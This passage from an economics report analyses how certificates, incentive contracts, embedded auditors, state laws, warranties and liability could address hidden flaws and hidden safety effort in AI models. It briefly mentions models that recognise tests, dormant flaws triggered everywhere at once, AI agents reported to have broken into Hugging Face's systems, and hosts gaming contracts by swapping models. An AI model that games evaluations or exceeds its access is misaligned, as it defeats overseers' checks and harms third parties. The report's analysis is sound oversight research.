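| Expected gain if the developer is 30% sure | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The confident developer pays the extra 5 for the lenient test, and the doubtful one takes the strict test. This sorting suits the regulator. If the developers' beliefs are accurate, only 2.4% of the confident developers' approved models are flawed, so a stricter test would mainly keep good models off the market. Among the doubtful developers' approved models, 19% are flawed, but 34% would be under the lenient test.

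Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator who controls the pass marks, fees and rewards can always design such a menu and do as well as if it knew every applicant's belief. The menu costs almost nothing more than offering everyone the same contract. If the market sets the reward, as it does for drugs, the menu works only over the limited range where relaxing the test raises a good product's chance of approval by more than a bad one's.

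The regulator also has to know how often good and bad products pass each test. Drug regulators can work out these rates from the size of a trial. Nobody knows them for tests of a model's disposition, since a model may recognise the test. Shi and colleagues, like Bates and colleagues, assume that applicants can't influence the result once they have chosen a test, but a developer can do so, for example by training its model on similar questions.

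### Certificates that few customers understand

Even an accurate certificate is useful only if customers respond to it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models this problem. Many AI answers are credence goods, meaning that buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. For example, a customer may never find out that a persuasive legal or medical answer was wrong.

In the model, two companies each choose between offering a reliable AI and a less reliable one. The reliable version costs more to develop and run, and is slower. Its seller can buy a truthful certificate, but only some customers understand it, and the rest choose mainly on price and speed. The seller can increase the share who understand it by spending more on certification.

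Suppose that reliability is worth 16 to a customer, as in the running example, and costs 10 to supply, and that the reliable model's slower answers reduce its value to customers by 2. Each customer who switched to the reliable model would create a net gain of 4. If half of customers understand the certificate, reliability adds only 8 − 2 = 6 to what customers will pay on average, which doesn't cover the extra cost of 10. Even if the certificate is free and the reliable model has no extra development cost, more than 75% of customers would have to understand the certificate before either company gained by offering the reliable model.

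Zhang, Li and Bao call the result a "quality trap", in which both companies sell the less reliable model although customers would be better off if at least one of them didn't. Customers who ignore the certificate would benefit from reliability as much as anyone else, but they won't pay for it in advance.

The result depends partly on the economic model's assumptions about pricing and customers. It assumes that each company charges everyone the same price and that customers have other reasons to prefer one company, such as a familiar interface, so a seller can't easily target those who understand the certificate. In the example, those customers would pay 14 extra for an AI model that costs 10 extra to supply. A developer that could sell to them separately, perhaps through contracts with hospitals or banks, could make a profit even if few other customers understood the certificate.

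Zhang, Li and Bao say their model differs from a standard lemons model because companies choose their quality instead of having fixed hidden types. In this report's terms, certificates fail in their model because they don't reward effort enough. They suggest making certificates easier to compare, or setting minimum standards where mistakes are always serious. They also find that liability makes reliable models more profitable without customers having to understand anything. Like Fryer, they would reduce liability for companies that pass an audit, but their aim is to encourage better models, whereas Fryer wants companies' choices to reveal which are risky.

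### What certifiers choose to reveal

Certifiers have their own interests. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, treats the accuracy of certifiers' reports as a main question. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

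The five models worth between 80 and 96 show why. Suppose the certifier charges every developer the same fee. If it publishes each model's exact worth, the most it can collect is 18, by charging 6 and certifying the best three. If it charged more, some of those three would drop out. Suppose instead that it certifies any model worth at least 80 and publishes nothing else. All five models qualify, and a certified model sells for the average of 88. If customers assume that an uncertified model is worth only 80, every developer will pay up to 8 for the certificate, so the certifier can collect 40 without giving customers any information that helps them choose among the five.

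Certifiers often withhold detail. *Coarse Grades* notes that those that award pass-or-fail labels, such as the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact results confidential. In America, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact consumption.

Uninformative certificates do more damage when developers can choose how good their models are, because a developer gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve quality than they would have without one, but quality remains lower than it would be if buyers could observe it directly.

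Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This matters for proposals to let private organisations check AI companies. The Great American AI Act, a bill in Congress, builds on the idea of independent verification organisations, according to a Washington Examiner article by one of the people who developed it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a market in regulation, partly because legislators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Competition would help customers only if certifiers had to compete on how much they reveal, because developers who can choose their certifier freely may prefer the one with the easiest test.

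### After the certificate

These remedies all give customers information about a model as it was when the developer signalled, published, chose from the menu or passed the test. That is enough if the model's safety depends only on its weights and the host keeps serving those weights. But suppose the developer spends 10 a year on safety, including 6 on monitoring the model in use. Once the model is certified, the developer can sell it at 96, stop the monitoring and raise its profit from 8 to 14 without losing the certificate.

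## Remedies for hidden effort: monitoring and payment by results

If a developer can save 10 by skipping safety work that nobody sees, it needs a reason to do the work. Customers can provide one by making the price depend on what happens during the year, or someone can monitor the work.

### A penalty for failure

Suppose the developer agrees to pay the customer a penalty P after a serious failure. It expects to pay 0.02P if it does the safety work and 0.10P if it doesn't. The work costs 10, so the developer does it if

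0.08P ≥ 10, or P ≥ 125

The penalty need not make the developer worse off, because the price can rise to offset it. At P = 125, a developer that does the work expects to pay 2.5 a year in penalties. If the price is 95.5, the developer earns 95.5 − 88 − 2.5 = 5 and the customer gains 3. Both do as well as they would at a price of 93 if the customer could watch the work.

However, the developer has to refund the whole price and pay another 29.5 after a failure, and many customers can only withhold a fee. If the customer pays only at the end of a year without a serious failure, the fee must also be at least 125 to make the work worthwhile for the developer, who collects it in 98% of years. The customer would then pay 122.5 on average for a model worth 96, and would do better to buy a flawed model for 80. A contract that caps the developer's liability at the fees paid has the same weakness.

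### What payment should depend on

One customer's record is poor evidence of effort, since even a flawed model usually gets through the year. Bengt Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out what else a contract should take into account. Under his informativeness principle, pay should depend on any signal that carries information about effort beyond what the result already gives. Let x be the result, y another signal, e the effort, and f(x, y; e) the probability of seeing both. The signal y is useless only if

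f(x, y; e) = g(x, y) × h(x; e)

which means that once the employer knows x, effort makes no difference to how likely y is.

Extra signals are valuable in Holmstrom's theory because workers dislike risk and want compensation for bearing it. Better evidence lets the employer give the same incentive with less risk. If the employer doesn't mind risk, the best payment s satisfies

1/u′(s) = λ + μ × (f_e / f)

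Here u′(s) is the worker's extra satisfaction from a little more money, and λ and μ are constants. The ratio f_e/f measures how much more likely the evidence would be if the worker tried slightly harder. Pay therefore rises with evidence of effort, even when the employer has no other use for that evidence.

If a developer didn't mind risk and could afford any penalty, a penalty of 125 for failure would be enough without extra signals. When penalties are limited, extra signals, such as the experience of other customers, allow smaller penalties to work. The test described earlier, in which a hundred customers pool their records, catches about 94% of flawed models and wrongly fails about 2% of sound ones. If each customer withholds a sum H when a model fails this test, the developer does the work as long as 0.92H is at least 10. H therefore need only be about 11, which customers can hold back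 from an ordinary fee.

Evidence about luck also helps in judging a developer's effort. If a new kind of attack defeats every developer's models in the same week, a failure that week is weaker evidence of neglect than a failure in a week without such an attack, so the penalty should be smaller.

### Contracts that test which model the host used

Computer scientists have applied this theory to hosts that may secretly serve a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) points out that customers usually pay a fixed rate per token regardless of the text's quality, so the host profits by using the cheapest model it can. It proposes scoring each answer automatically and paying according to the score. It assumes that the customer can't charge the host a penalty and knows nothing about the host's costs except that the best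 model costs at most b more to run than the cheapest.

Saig and colleagues prove that the best payment rule is a statistical test of which model produced the answer, multiplied by a sum of money. In the simplest case, the customer pays in full if the test points to the expensive model and nothing if it doesn't. Such a test can make a false positive, by passing the cheap model's work, or a false negative, by failing the expensive model's work. A customer who wants to keep the largest possible payment as low as possible should choose the test with the smallest sum of the two error rates, and the payment is then

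b / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

A customer who cares about the average payment should instead minimise the ratio of the cheap model's pass rate to the expensive model's. The average payment is then

b / (1 − cheap model's pass rate / expensive model's pass rate)

The fee for a failure-free year is a rule of this kind. The test is a year without failures, which the flawed model passes 90% of the time and the sound one 98%, so the average payment is 10 / (1 − 0.90/0.98) = 122.5, as found above.

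The two Anthropic models from the first section show how much a customer can save with better evidence. Opus succeeds on 61% of tasks and costs 27.03 per task to run, while Sonnet succeeds on 50% and costs 8.05. If the customer judges each task separately, it has to pay 18.98/0.11, or about 173, for each success, which averages about 105 per task, nearly four times what Opus costs to run. If the customer judges a hundred tasks together, it can offer a bonus for at least 56 successes, which Opus achieves about 87% of the time and Sonnet about 14%. A bonus of roughly 26 per task is then enough, plus a small fixed fee to cover the rest of the host's costs.

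Targets like this have a weakness. A host that keeps count can use Opus until the fifty-sixth success and Sonnet for the remaining tasks.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and its coding version, CodeLlama. On two sets of programming problems, the payment needed to get the host to run the largest model depended on the gap between the models' pass rates, not on how hard the problems were. The easier set needed the larger payment because the smaller models' pass rates were closer to the largest model's. Not knowing the host's costs raised the payment by about 15%.

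For conversation, Saig and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given to the models' answers. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst score, a basic fee for most answers and a bonus for the best. They concede that benchmark questions are much less varied than real requests. A contract like this also rewards only what the judge can detect in a single answer, so it does not cover a disposition that appears once in ten thousand conversations.

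### When customers can leave at any time

A bonus for 56 successes in 100 tasks works only if the customer stays for all 100. Most customers of AI services can cancel at any time, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can make otherwise workable contracts fail.

Suppose the customer pays for each success, but has only one problem to solve and leaves once the model solves it. The host then receives one payment whichever model it uses, so raising the payment doesn't give it a reason to choose the better model. On average, Opus needs 1/0.61 attempts, at a cost of 27.03/0.61 = 44.3, while Sonnet needs two, at a cost of 16.1. The host therefore earns about 28 more by using Sonnet. In general, paying per success works for such a customer only if the better model's success rate is higher by at least the same factor as its cost. Here Opus succeeds 1.22 times as often as Sonnet and costs 3.36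 times as much per attempt.

Another rule is to pay only if every task has succeeded. For a fixed number of tasks, this gets the customer the better model for the lowest average payment, because an unbroken run of successes best distinguishes the two models. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the record always ends in a failure and the host is never paid. The host would spend 69.3 on average before that failure with Opus and 16.1 with Sonnet, so it uses Sonnet, if it accepts the contract at all.

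The solution is to keep a running score, M, of how many times more likely the record is under the cheap model than under the expensive one. M starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. The customer pays a fixed sum B on leaving if M is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise.

| Record when the customer leaves | M | Payment |
|---|---|---|
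| Success | 0.82 | B |
| Failure | 1.28 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 1.05 | 0 |
| Success, success, failure | 0.86 | B |

A customer who leaves after the first success no longer pays the same amount however many attempts it took, and one who leaves after a failure may still owe the full sum. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other rule works for every permitted way of leaving with a smaller maximum payment. The sum is

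B = the largest value, over all ways of leaving, of (extra cost of the better model) / (distance between the two models' records)

where the distance runs from 0, if the records look alike, to 1, if they never overlap. The customer must set B for the way of leaving that tempts the host most, because the host may guess how the customer plans to leave.

Under this version, an honest host that used Opus throughout would get nothing from 39% of customers who left after a single task. If the customer instead pays whenever M is at most 1/α, an honest host goes unpaid at most a share α of the time, but B has to be larger. If the customer doesn't know how often the cheap model succeeds, the host can promise a success rate, and the customer can keep a similar score of the evidence against that promise.

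The customer also needs enough bargaining power to insist on such terms, alone or with other customers. The proof covers only a host choosing between two policies, while real hosts can choose among many models. Velasevic and colleagues found that a contract designed to stop a host from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7 also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in a simulated case, a contract that deterred the host from using one cheap model did not deter it from using some others.

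### Failures too rare to price

These contracts work because ordinary tasks fail so often that a few dozen of them separate the models. Serious safety failures are much rarer. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, a model gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the customer needs enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 5%, which takes about

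n = 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 2% | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

In the running example a trial is one customer's year, so thirty such years without a failure would rule out the flawed model's 10% failure rate. But a sound model would have no failures in thirty years only about 55% of the time, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p.

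Developers can run a million simulated tasks much faster than customers can accumulate thirty thousand years of use. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. A model that recognises tests makes the trials unlike real use. And if some event can trigger a dormant flaw everywhere at once, the trials are not independent, so a hundred customers provide little more evidence than one.

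Penalties also become impractical when safety work reduces risk only slightly, because the penalty has to be at least the cost of the work divided by the reduction in risk. If work costing $10 million lowered the yearly chance of a disaster by one in ten thousand, the penalty would have to be at least $100 billion. Few developers could pay that, and one that couldn't would have too little reason to do the work.

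### Watching the work itself

An inspector who checks the developer's conduct directly doesn't have to wait for a disaster. If the inspector finds skipped work half the time and never accuses a developer that did the work, a penalty of 20 is enough to deter skipping the work, however rare failures are.

The safety work raises the total gain per customer from 2 to 8, so an inspector is worth hiring if it costs less than 6 per customer. One inspector can serve every customer of the same model, so the cost per customer is low in a large market. But each customer would rather let the others pay. The developer has reason to pay, since it can charge more once customers trust it, but it also has reason to pick a lenient inspector.

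Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, so customers learn little about the company's effort. At the second, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

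Under the proposal, auditors would see evidence in proportion to the audit's level, including training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. This evidence would show whether a developer cut its tests short or overruled its safety team, which customers could not learn from the model's answers. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them change, and automatic checks would cover the running service between full audits. These measures would deal with a developer that stops its monitoring after it receives a certificate.

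Under the proposal, the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, see the full report, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues don't settle who should pay for audits. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

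### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions and that the company cannot veto them.

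Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September. He wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. If they do all of this, they will see the work done before a sale, which customers cannot otherwise observe.

The first results covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The speedup matters for judging risk, but a customer can't learn from it whether anyone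 skipped a safety test.

METR also checked one of Anthropic's safety statements in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such risks. An outsider with only the public report would have had trouble making that criticism.

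Anthropic could require METR to remove any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether a finding depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on METR's word.

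METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and free tokens. Donors fund METR instead, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Because donors pay for a service that benefits customers and third parties, this arrangement avoids the problem of each customer waiting for the others to pay.

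*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. Refusing payment does not remove these conflicts, and a monitor that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to publish findings that would end that access.

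A few weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold, which is some evidence that METR does not simply defer to it. But the disagreement was mild, since both thought the risk was low. A finding that stopped Anthropic from releasing a model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR also refuses payment from OpenAI. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and that scope determines what effort becomes visible. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a model is on sale for only a few months before its successor arrives, a three-month delay can keep customers from learning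 of a problem for most of the time they use the model.

### Audits and incident reports required by law

A voluntary monitor can see only what the company agrees to show, and a company with something to hide can refuse to be monitored. Several American states have begun to require some disclosure.

Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Developers can't avoid them by withdrawing an invitation, which answers one of Gyges's objections to METR. The audits will reveal more about a developer's effort if auditors check what it did, rather than only whether its documents are in order. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, it may look for one that asks few questions.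 If it also controls what the auditor publishes, customers may learn little more than that an audit took place.

California's and New York's laws focus on incident reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes both. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027. It gives frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

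An incident report shows a result, not the effort behind it, but it is still useful because the pooled records described earlier depend on someone collecting failures from many customers. The developer writes the report at its own expense and decides how to describe what happened, so it has no outside author's work to redact. The deadlines leave it little time to delay the report.

But the developer may prefer not to report a failure. Suppose a customer suffers a serious failure and doesn't know that the model caused it. Under the contract at the start of this section, the developer would owe 125 if it admitted the cause. If the failure counts as a reportable incident, hiding it risks a fine of 1. Payment by results therefore gives developers a stronger reason to hide failures, and a fine this small does little to offset it. Whistleblowers may do more, since an engineer who knows what happened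 can report it regardless of the fine.

### Moving effort to where monitors look

Critics of monitoring can object that a developer will do more of the work that monitors check and less of everything else, like the teachers and factory workers in the multitask theory. Cotra (2026) raises a version of this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

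As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers, to change the scope of an audit when something new comes up, and to protect the criteria from gaming. A developer that doesn't know what an auditor will examine has less reason to neglect any one area. Evaluators who work on site can also notice problems that nobody had thought to look for. METR's proposal for future assessments includes asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, which is close to Cotra's worry about benchmarks.

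Monitoring can also be combined with payment by results, because a penalty for failure gives the developer a reason to do all kinds of work that prevent failures, including work no one monitors. Suppose the safety work has two parts, each costing 5. Running a set of tests lowers the yearly chance of failure by 3 percentage points, and investigating odd behaviour lowers it by 5. An inspector can confirm that the developer ran the tests but can't judge the investigations.

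| Arrangement | Work the developer does | Yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no inspector | None | 10% |
| Inspector only | Tests | 7% |
| Penalty of 125 only | Investigations | 5% |
| Inspector and penalty of 100 | Both | 2% |

When the developer can choose separately whether to run the tests and whether to carry out the investigations, a penalty of 125 is no longer enough. The investigations are still worthwhile because they save 6.25 in expected penalties, but the tests save only 3.75 and cost 5. Without an inspector, the penalty would have to be about 167 for the developer to do both. If an inspector ensures that the developer runs the tests, a penalty of 100 is enough to make the investigations worthwhile.

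The inspector here checks that the developer has done a fixed amount of testing and doesn't reward it for doing more, so the developer gains nothing by moving money from investigations to tests. But this combination still depends on the penalty, so it can't protect investigations whose only purpose is to prevent a disaster too rare or too large for any developer to pay for. Protecting those requires experts who can judge the investigations themselves and have access to the developer's private evidence. If the developer can redact that evidence, outsiders can't check the experts' judgement.

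## Warranties, liability and insurance, which act on both problems

If a developer has to pay for its model's failures, selling a flawed model costs it more and safety work saves it money, even if customers don't test the model or monitor the developer. The developer may have to pay because it promised to in a warranty or because the law holds it liable. Insurance moves the cost to an insurer, which then has its own reason to find out how safe the model is.

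### How much a warranty has to pay

In the running example, a developer does the safety work if each serious failure costs it at least 125, as the previous section showed. A warranty that pays the customer 125 for each serious failure would therefore be enough to deal with hidden effort.

It would not be enough to show which models are sound if developers can't change the models they have. Let W be the amount that a warranty pays after a failure, and suppose customers believe that any model sold with the warranty is sound. They will pay 96 + 0.02W for it. The developer of a flawed model can make the same offer, and would expect to earn

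96 + 0.02W − 78 − 0.10W = 18 − 0.08W

The seller would earn 2 by selling the model honestly without a warranty. Passing the model off as sound is profitable until W reaches 200, because the seller gains a premium of 16 but pays W in an extra 8% of years.

| Warranty pays | Developer's gain from skipping the safety work | Gain from passing off a flawed model as sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 |
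| 100 | 2 | 8 |
| 125 | 0 | 6 |
| 150 | −2 | 4 |
| 200 | −6 | 0 |

The larger amount, 200, is the customer's whole loss, and it would be at any failure rates. Customers pay more for a sound model because it spares them some losses of 200, so an impostor has to give back that whole premium only if it pays 200 each time one of those losses occurs. The amount needed to reward effort is smaller because the safety work costs 10, less than the 16 it saves customers.

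A full warranty costs an honest developer nothing on average. Customers will pay 100 for a model whose failures cost them nothing, so the developer of a sound model earns 100 − 88 − 4 = 8, as much as it could earn if customers could see that the model was sound. In Spence's theory of education, by contrast, better workers spend money and effort on a signal and never get it back.

Grossman's 1981 article applies its argument about disclosure to warranties. Sellers of the best products offer full warranties, and customers take anything less as a sign of lower quality. This works only if customers know roughly how often bad products fail. *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (Spence, 1977) examines what happens when they don't. If customers think that every model fails only 2% of the time, they will pay 96 for a flawed model without a warranty, and its developer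 earns 18. The developer of a sound model with a full warranty earns 8, so developers sell flawed models without warranties. A law that made every developer compensate customers in full would make sound models more profitable, because developers would earn 8 from a sound model and 2 from a flawed one, even if customers still had the failure rates wrong.

### Warranties from developers that don't know their model's type

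A warranty can signal that a model is sound only if the developer knows whether it is. If half of all models are sound and no developer knows whether its own is, each developer expects to pay out 12 a year on a full warranty. All developers are then equally willing to offer one, so customers learn nothing about a model from the offer, though the warranty still compensates them if the model fails.

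The warranty can still reward effort. In the earlier version of the example with luck, safety work raises the chance of getting a sound model from 10% to 90%. It therefore lowers the yearly chance of failure from 9.2% to 2.8%, and the developer does the work if

0.064W ≥ 10, or W ≥ 156.25

The amount is higher than 125 because a developer that does the work may still end up with a flawed model, and one that skips it may get a sound model by luck.

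### When the customer can be careless too

Customers also affect how often a model fails, for example by checking its riskier work or by giving it access to systems it doesn't need. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, studied products whose reliability depends on both the seller's effort and the buyer's care. The more the warranty pays, the more reason the seller has to make a reliable product and the less reason the buyer has to look after it.

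Suppose that the failure rates in the running example apply only to customers who spend 2 a year checking the model's work, and that a customer who doesn't check adds 3 percentage points to the chance of failure. Without a warranty, checking saves an expected 6. With one, the customer bears only 200 − W of each loss, and checks if

0.03 × (200 − W) ≥ 2, or W ≤ 133

A warranty between 125 and 133 gets both sides to take care. A full warranty of 200 would separate sound models from flawed ones, but it would also make customers careless. If checking cost 3 instead of 2, customers would stop checking at any warranty above 100, and no single amount would get both sides to take care.

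The two sides could get around this by having the developer pay 125 after a failure, with 100 going to the customer and the rest to someone else, such as a safety charity. They would have to resist settling privately and splitting the other 25. The developer could also make payment depend on the customer's precautions. A developer that hosts its model can do this more easily than most manufacturers, since it can see which safety features a customer has switched off.

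### What AI contracts promise

Leading developers offer business customers almost none of this protection. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get the service "as is", with no warranty that its answers are accurate or error-free. Customers must judge whether an answer suits their purpose and whether it needs human review. If they establish a claim, they can't recover lost profits or lost data, and their damages can't exceed the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. This cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

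In a May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will materially match its documentation, but promises nothing about its safety in use. The agreement caps damages at 12 months' payments, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A version dated January 2026 has the same cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on the tracking site ConductAtlas. Under the gross negligence exception, a developer that recklessly skipped safety work could owe heavy damages, but the customer would have to prove that it did. OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes to arbitration, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. These terms make it harder for customers to pool the records that would reveal a flawed model.

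OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising their AI agents and for what those agents do.

These terms are harsh, though not all of them are peculiar to AI. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts:

| Share of contracts | AI vendors | Online software vendors generally |
|---|---|---|
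| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Most software companies cap their liability too, so the seven-point difference in the first row is weak evidence of anything specific to AI. The gap in warranties is much larger. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample, and the figures don't show how high the caps are.

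In the running example, a liability cap of one year's fees is too low to solve either problem. A customer who was certain to get the whole fee back after a failure would pay at most about 98 for a sound model. A developer that skipped the safety work would save 10 and expect to pay out only an extra 0.08 × 98 = 7.8, so it would skip the work. The developer of a flawed model would still gain about 8 by passing it off as sound. The cap would have to be about 1.3 years' fees to make the safety work worthwhile, and two years' fees to stop developers from passing off flawed models as sound.

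New customers have even less protection. If a model fails three months after a customer signs up, the customer can recover at most the three months' fees it has paid. These figures also depend on the developer paying up to the cap after every failure, but customers who bought the service "as is" may recover nothing.

### Why developers don't offer safety warranties

One explanation is market power. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that large businesses often accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. But a powerful seller can still profit from offering something that customers value at more than its cost. In the example, a developer that nobody trusts earns 2, and one with an adequate warranty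 can earn up to 8. Market power helps the developer keep that gain, so it isn't a reason to forgo it. Market power would matter more if customers undervalued warranties, as in Spence's article, and no rival's offer drew their attention to them.

Ignorance of the model's type doesn't fully explain this either, because a developer that thinks its model is equally likely to be sound or flawed could add the expected payout of 12 to its price, and customers with the same beliefs would pay it. But the developer can't spread this risk across its customers, because they all use the same model. Under a full warranty, a developer with a hundred customers expects to pay 400 a year if its model is sound and 2,000 if it is flawed. If something triggered a hidden flaw for every customer at once, it would owe 20,000, or two years' revenue. Capping each customer's payout at their annual fees would limit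 the total to one year's revenue even then, which may be why developers choose such a cap.

Customers' own conduct is another plausible reason. A warranty makes some customers careless, and it also attracts those with the riskiest uses. Suppose a sound model fails 1% of the time in routine work and 3% of the time in risky work, and half of customers do each. A full warranty would cost the developer 2 for each routine customer and 6 for each risky one, or 4 on average. If the warranty were optional and priced at 4, only risky customers would buy it, since it is worth only 2 to the others, and the developer would lose 2 on each sale. This is adverse selection with the customer as the better-informed side, as in ordinary insurance.

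Correlated losses don't always stop a developer from making an uncapped promise. The one strong promise developers give is to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property, and both Anthropic and OpenAI leave it outside the cap. Copyright claims can be very large, and claims about shared training data could reach many customers at once. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

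Customers' conduct doesn't always prevent a developer from offering a safety warranty, because the developer can set conditions. OpenAI withdraws its protection against infringement claims over the model's output if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features, or should have known that the output was infringing. It could attach similar conditions to a safety warranty.

A safety warranty would be harder to administer than protection against copyright claims, though. The developer chose the training data, and a court can decide whether a text infringes a copyright. When an AI agent deletes a company's records, the cause may be the model's disposition, a careless instruction, excessive access or a combination, and the parties may never agree on which. This difficulty and the risk of many claims at once seem to explain the lack of safety warranties better than market power or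 ignorance does, although the contracts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Something like a warranty exists where failure is easy to define. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. According to CSIS, Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the client and pays if the AI system misses the target. Such a target suits a mortgage-screening tool, which makes thousands of similar decisions, but not a disposition that appears only in unusual situations.

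### Harm to people outside the contract

A warranty protects only the customer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for the wider community's defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

Suppose each serious failure costs third parties 300, on top of the customer's 200, and that customers can see everything about the model and the developer's work. For an extra 3 a year, the developer could lower a sound model's chance of failure from 2% to 1%, which would save the customer 2 and third parties 3 on average, a total of 5. But the customer won't pay 3 to save 2, so the developer doesn't do it. Because customers can see everything, neither adverse selection nor moral hazard between them and the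 developer explains the result. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes this problem as the main market failure in AI risk, because developers and their customers get most of the benefits while third parties bear most of the risk.

If the law makes the developer compensate third parties, the extra work saves it 3 in damages and lets it charge customers 2 more, so it does the work. Liability caps in customer contracts can't take away a third party's right to sue, but contracts can change who ends up paying. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application.

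Making customers pay for harm to third parties would work if they could see what they were buying. A customer that has to pay the 300 would value the extra safety work at 5 and would pay 3 for it, but not if it can't tell whether the developer did the work. The problems of hidden type and hidden effort then return with more money at stake, because the customer's loss now includes the harm to third parties.

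Victims may also struggle to win in court. CSIS notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and that people harmed by AI in Britain generally have to prove negligence, although the industry has no settled standard of care.

### Developers that couldn't pay

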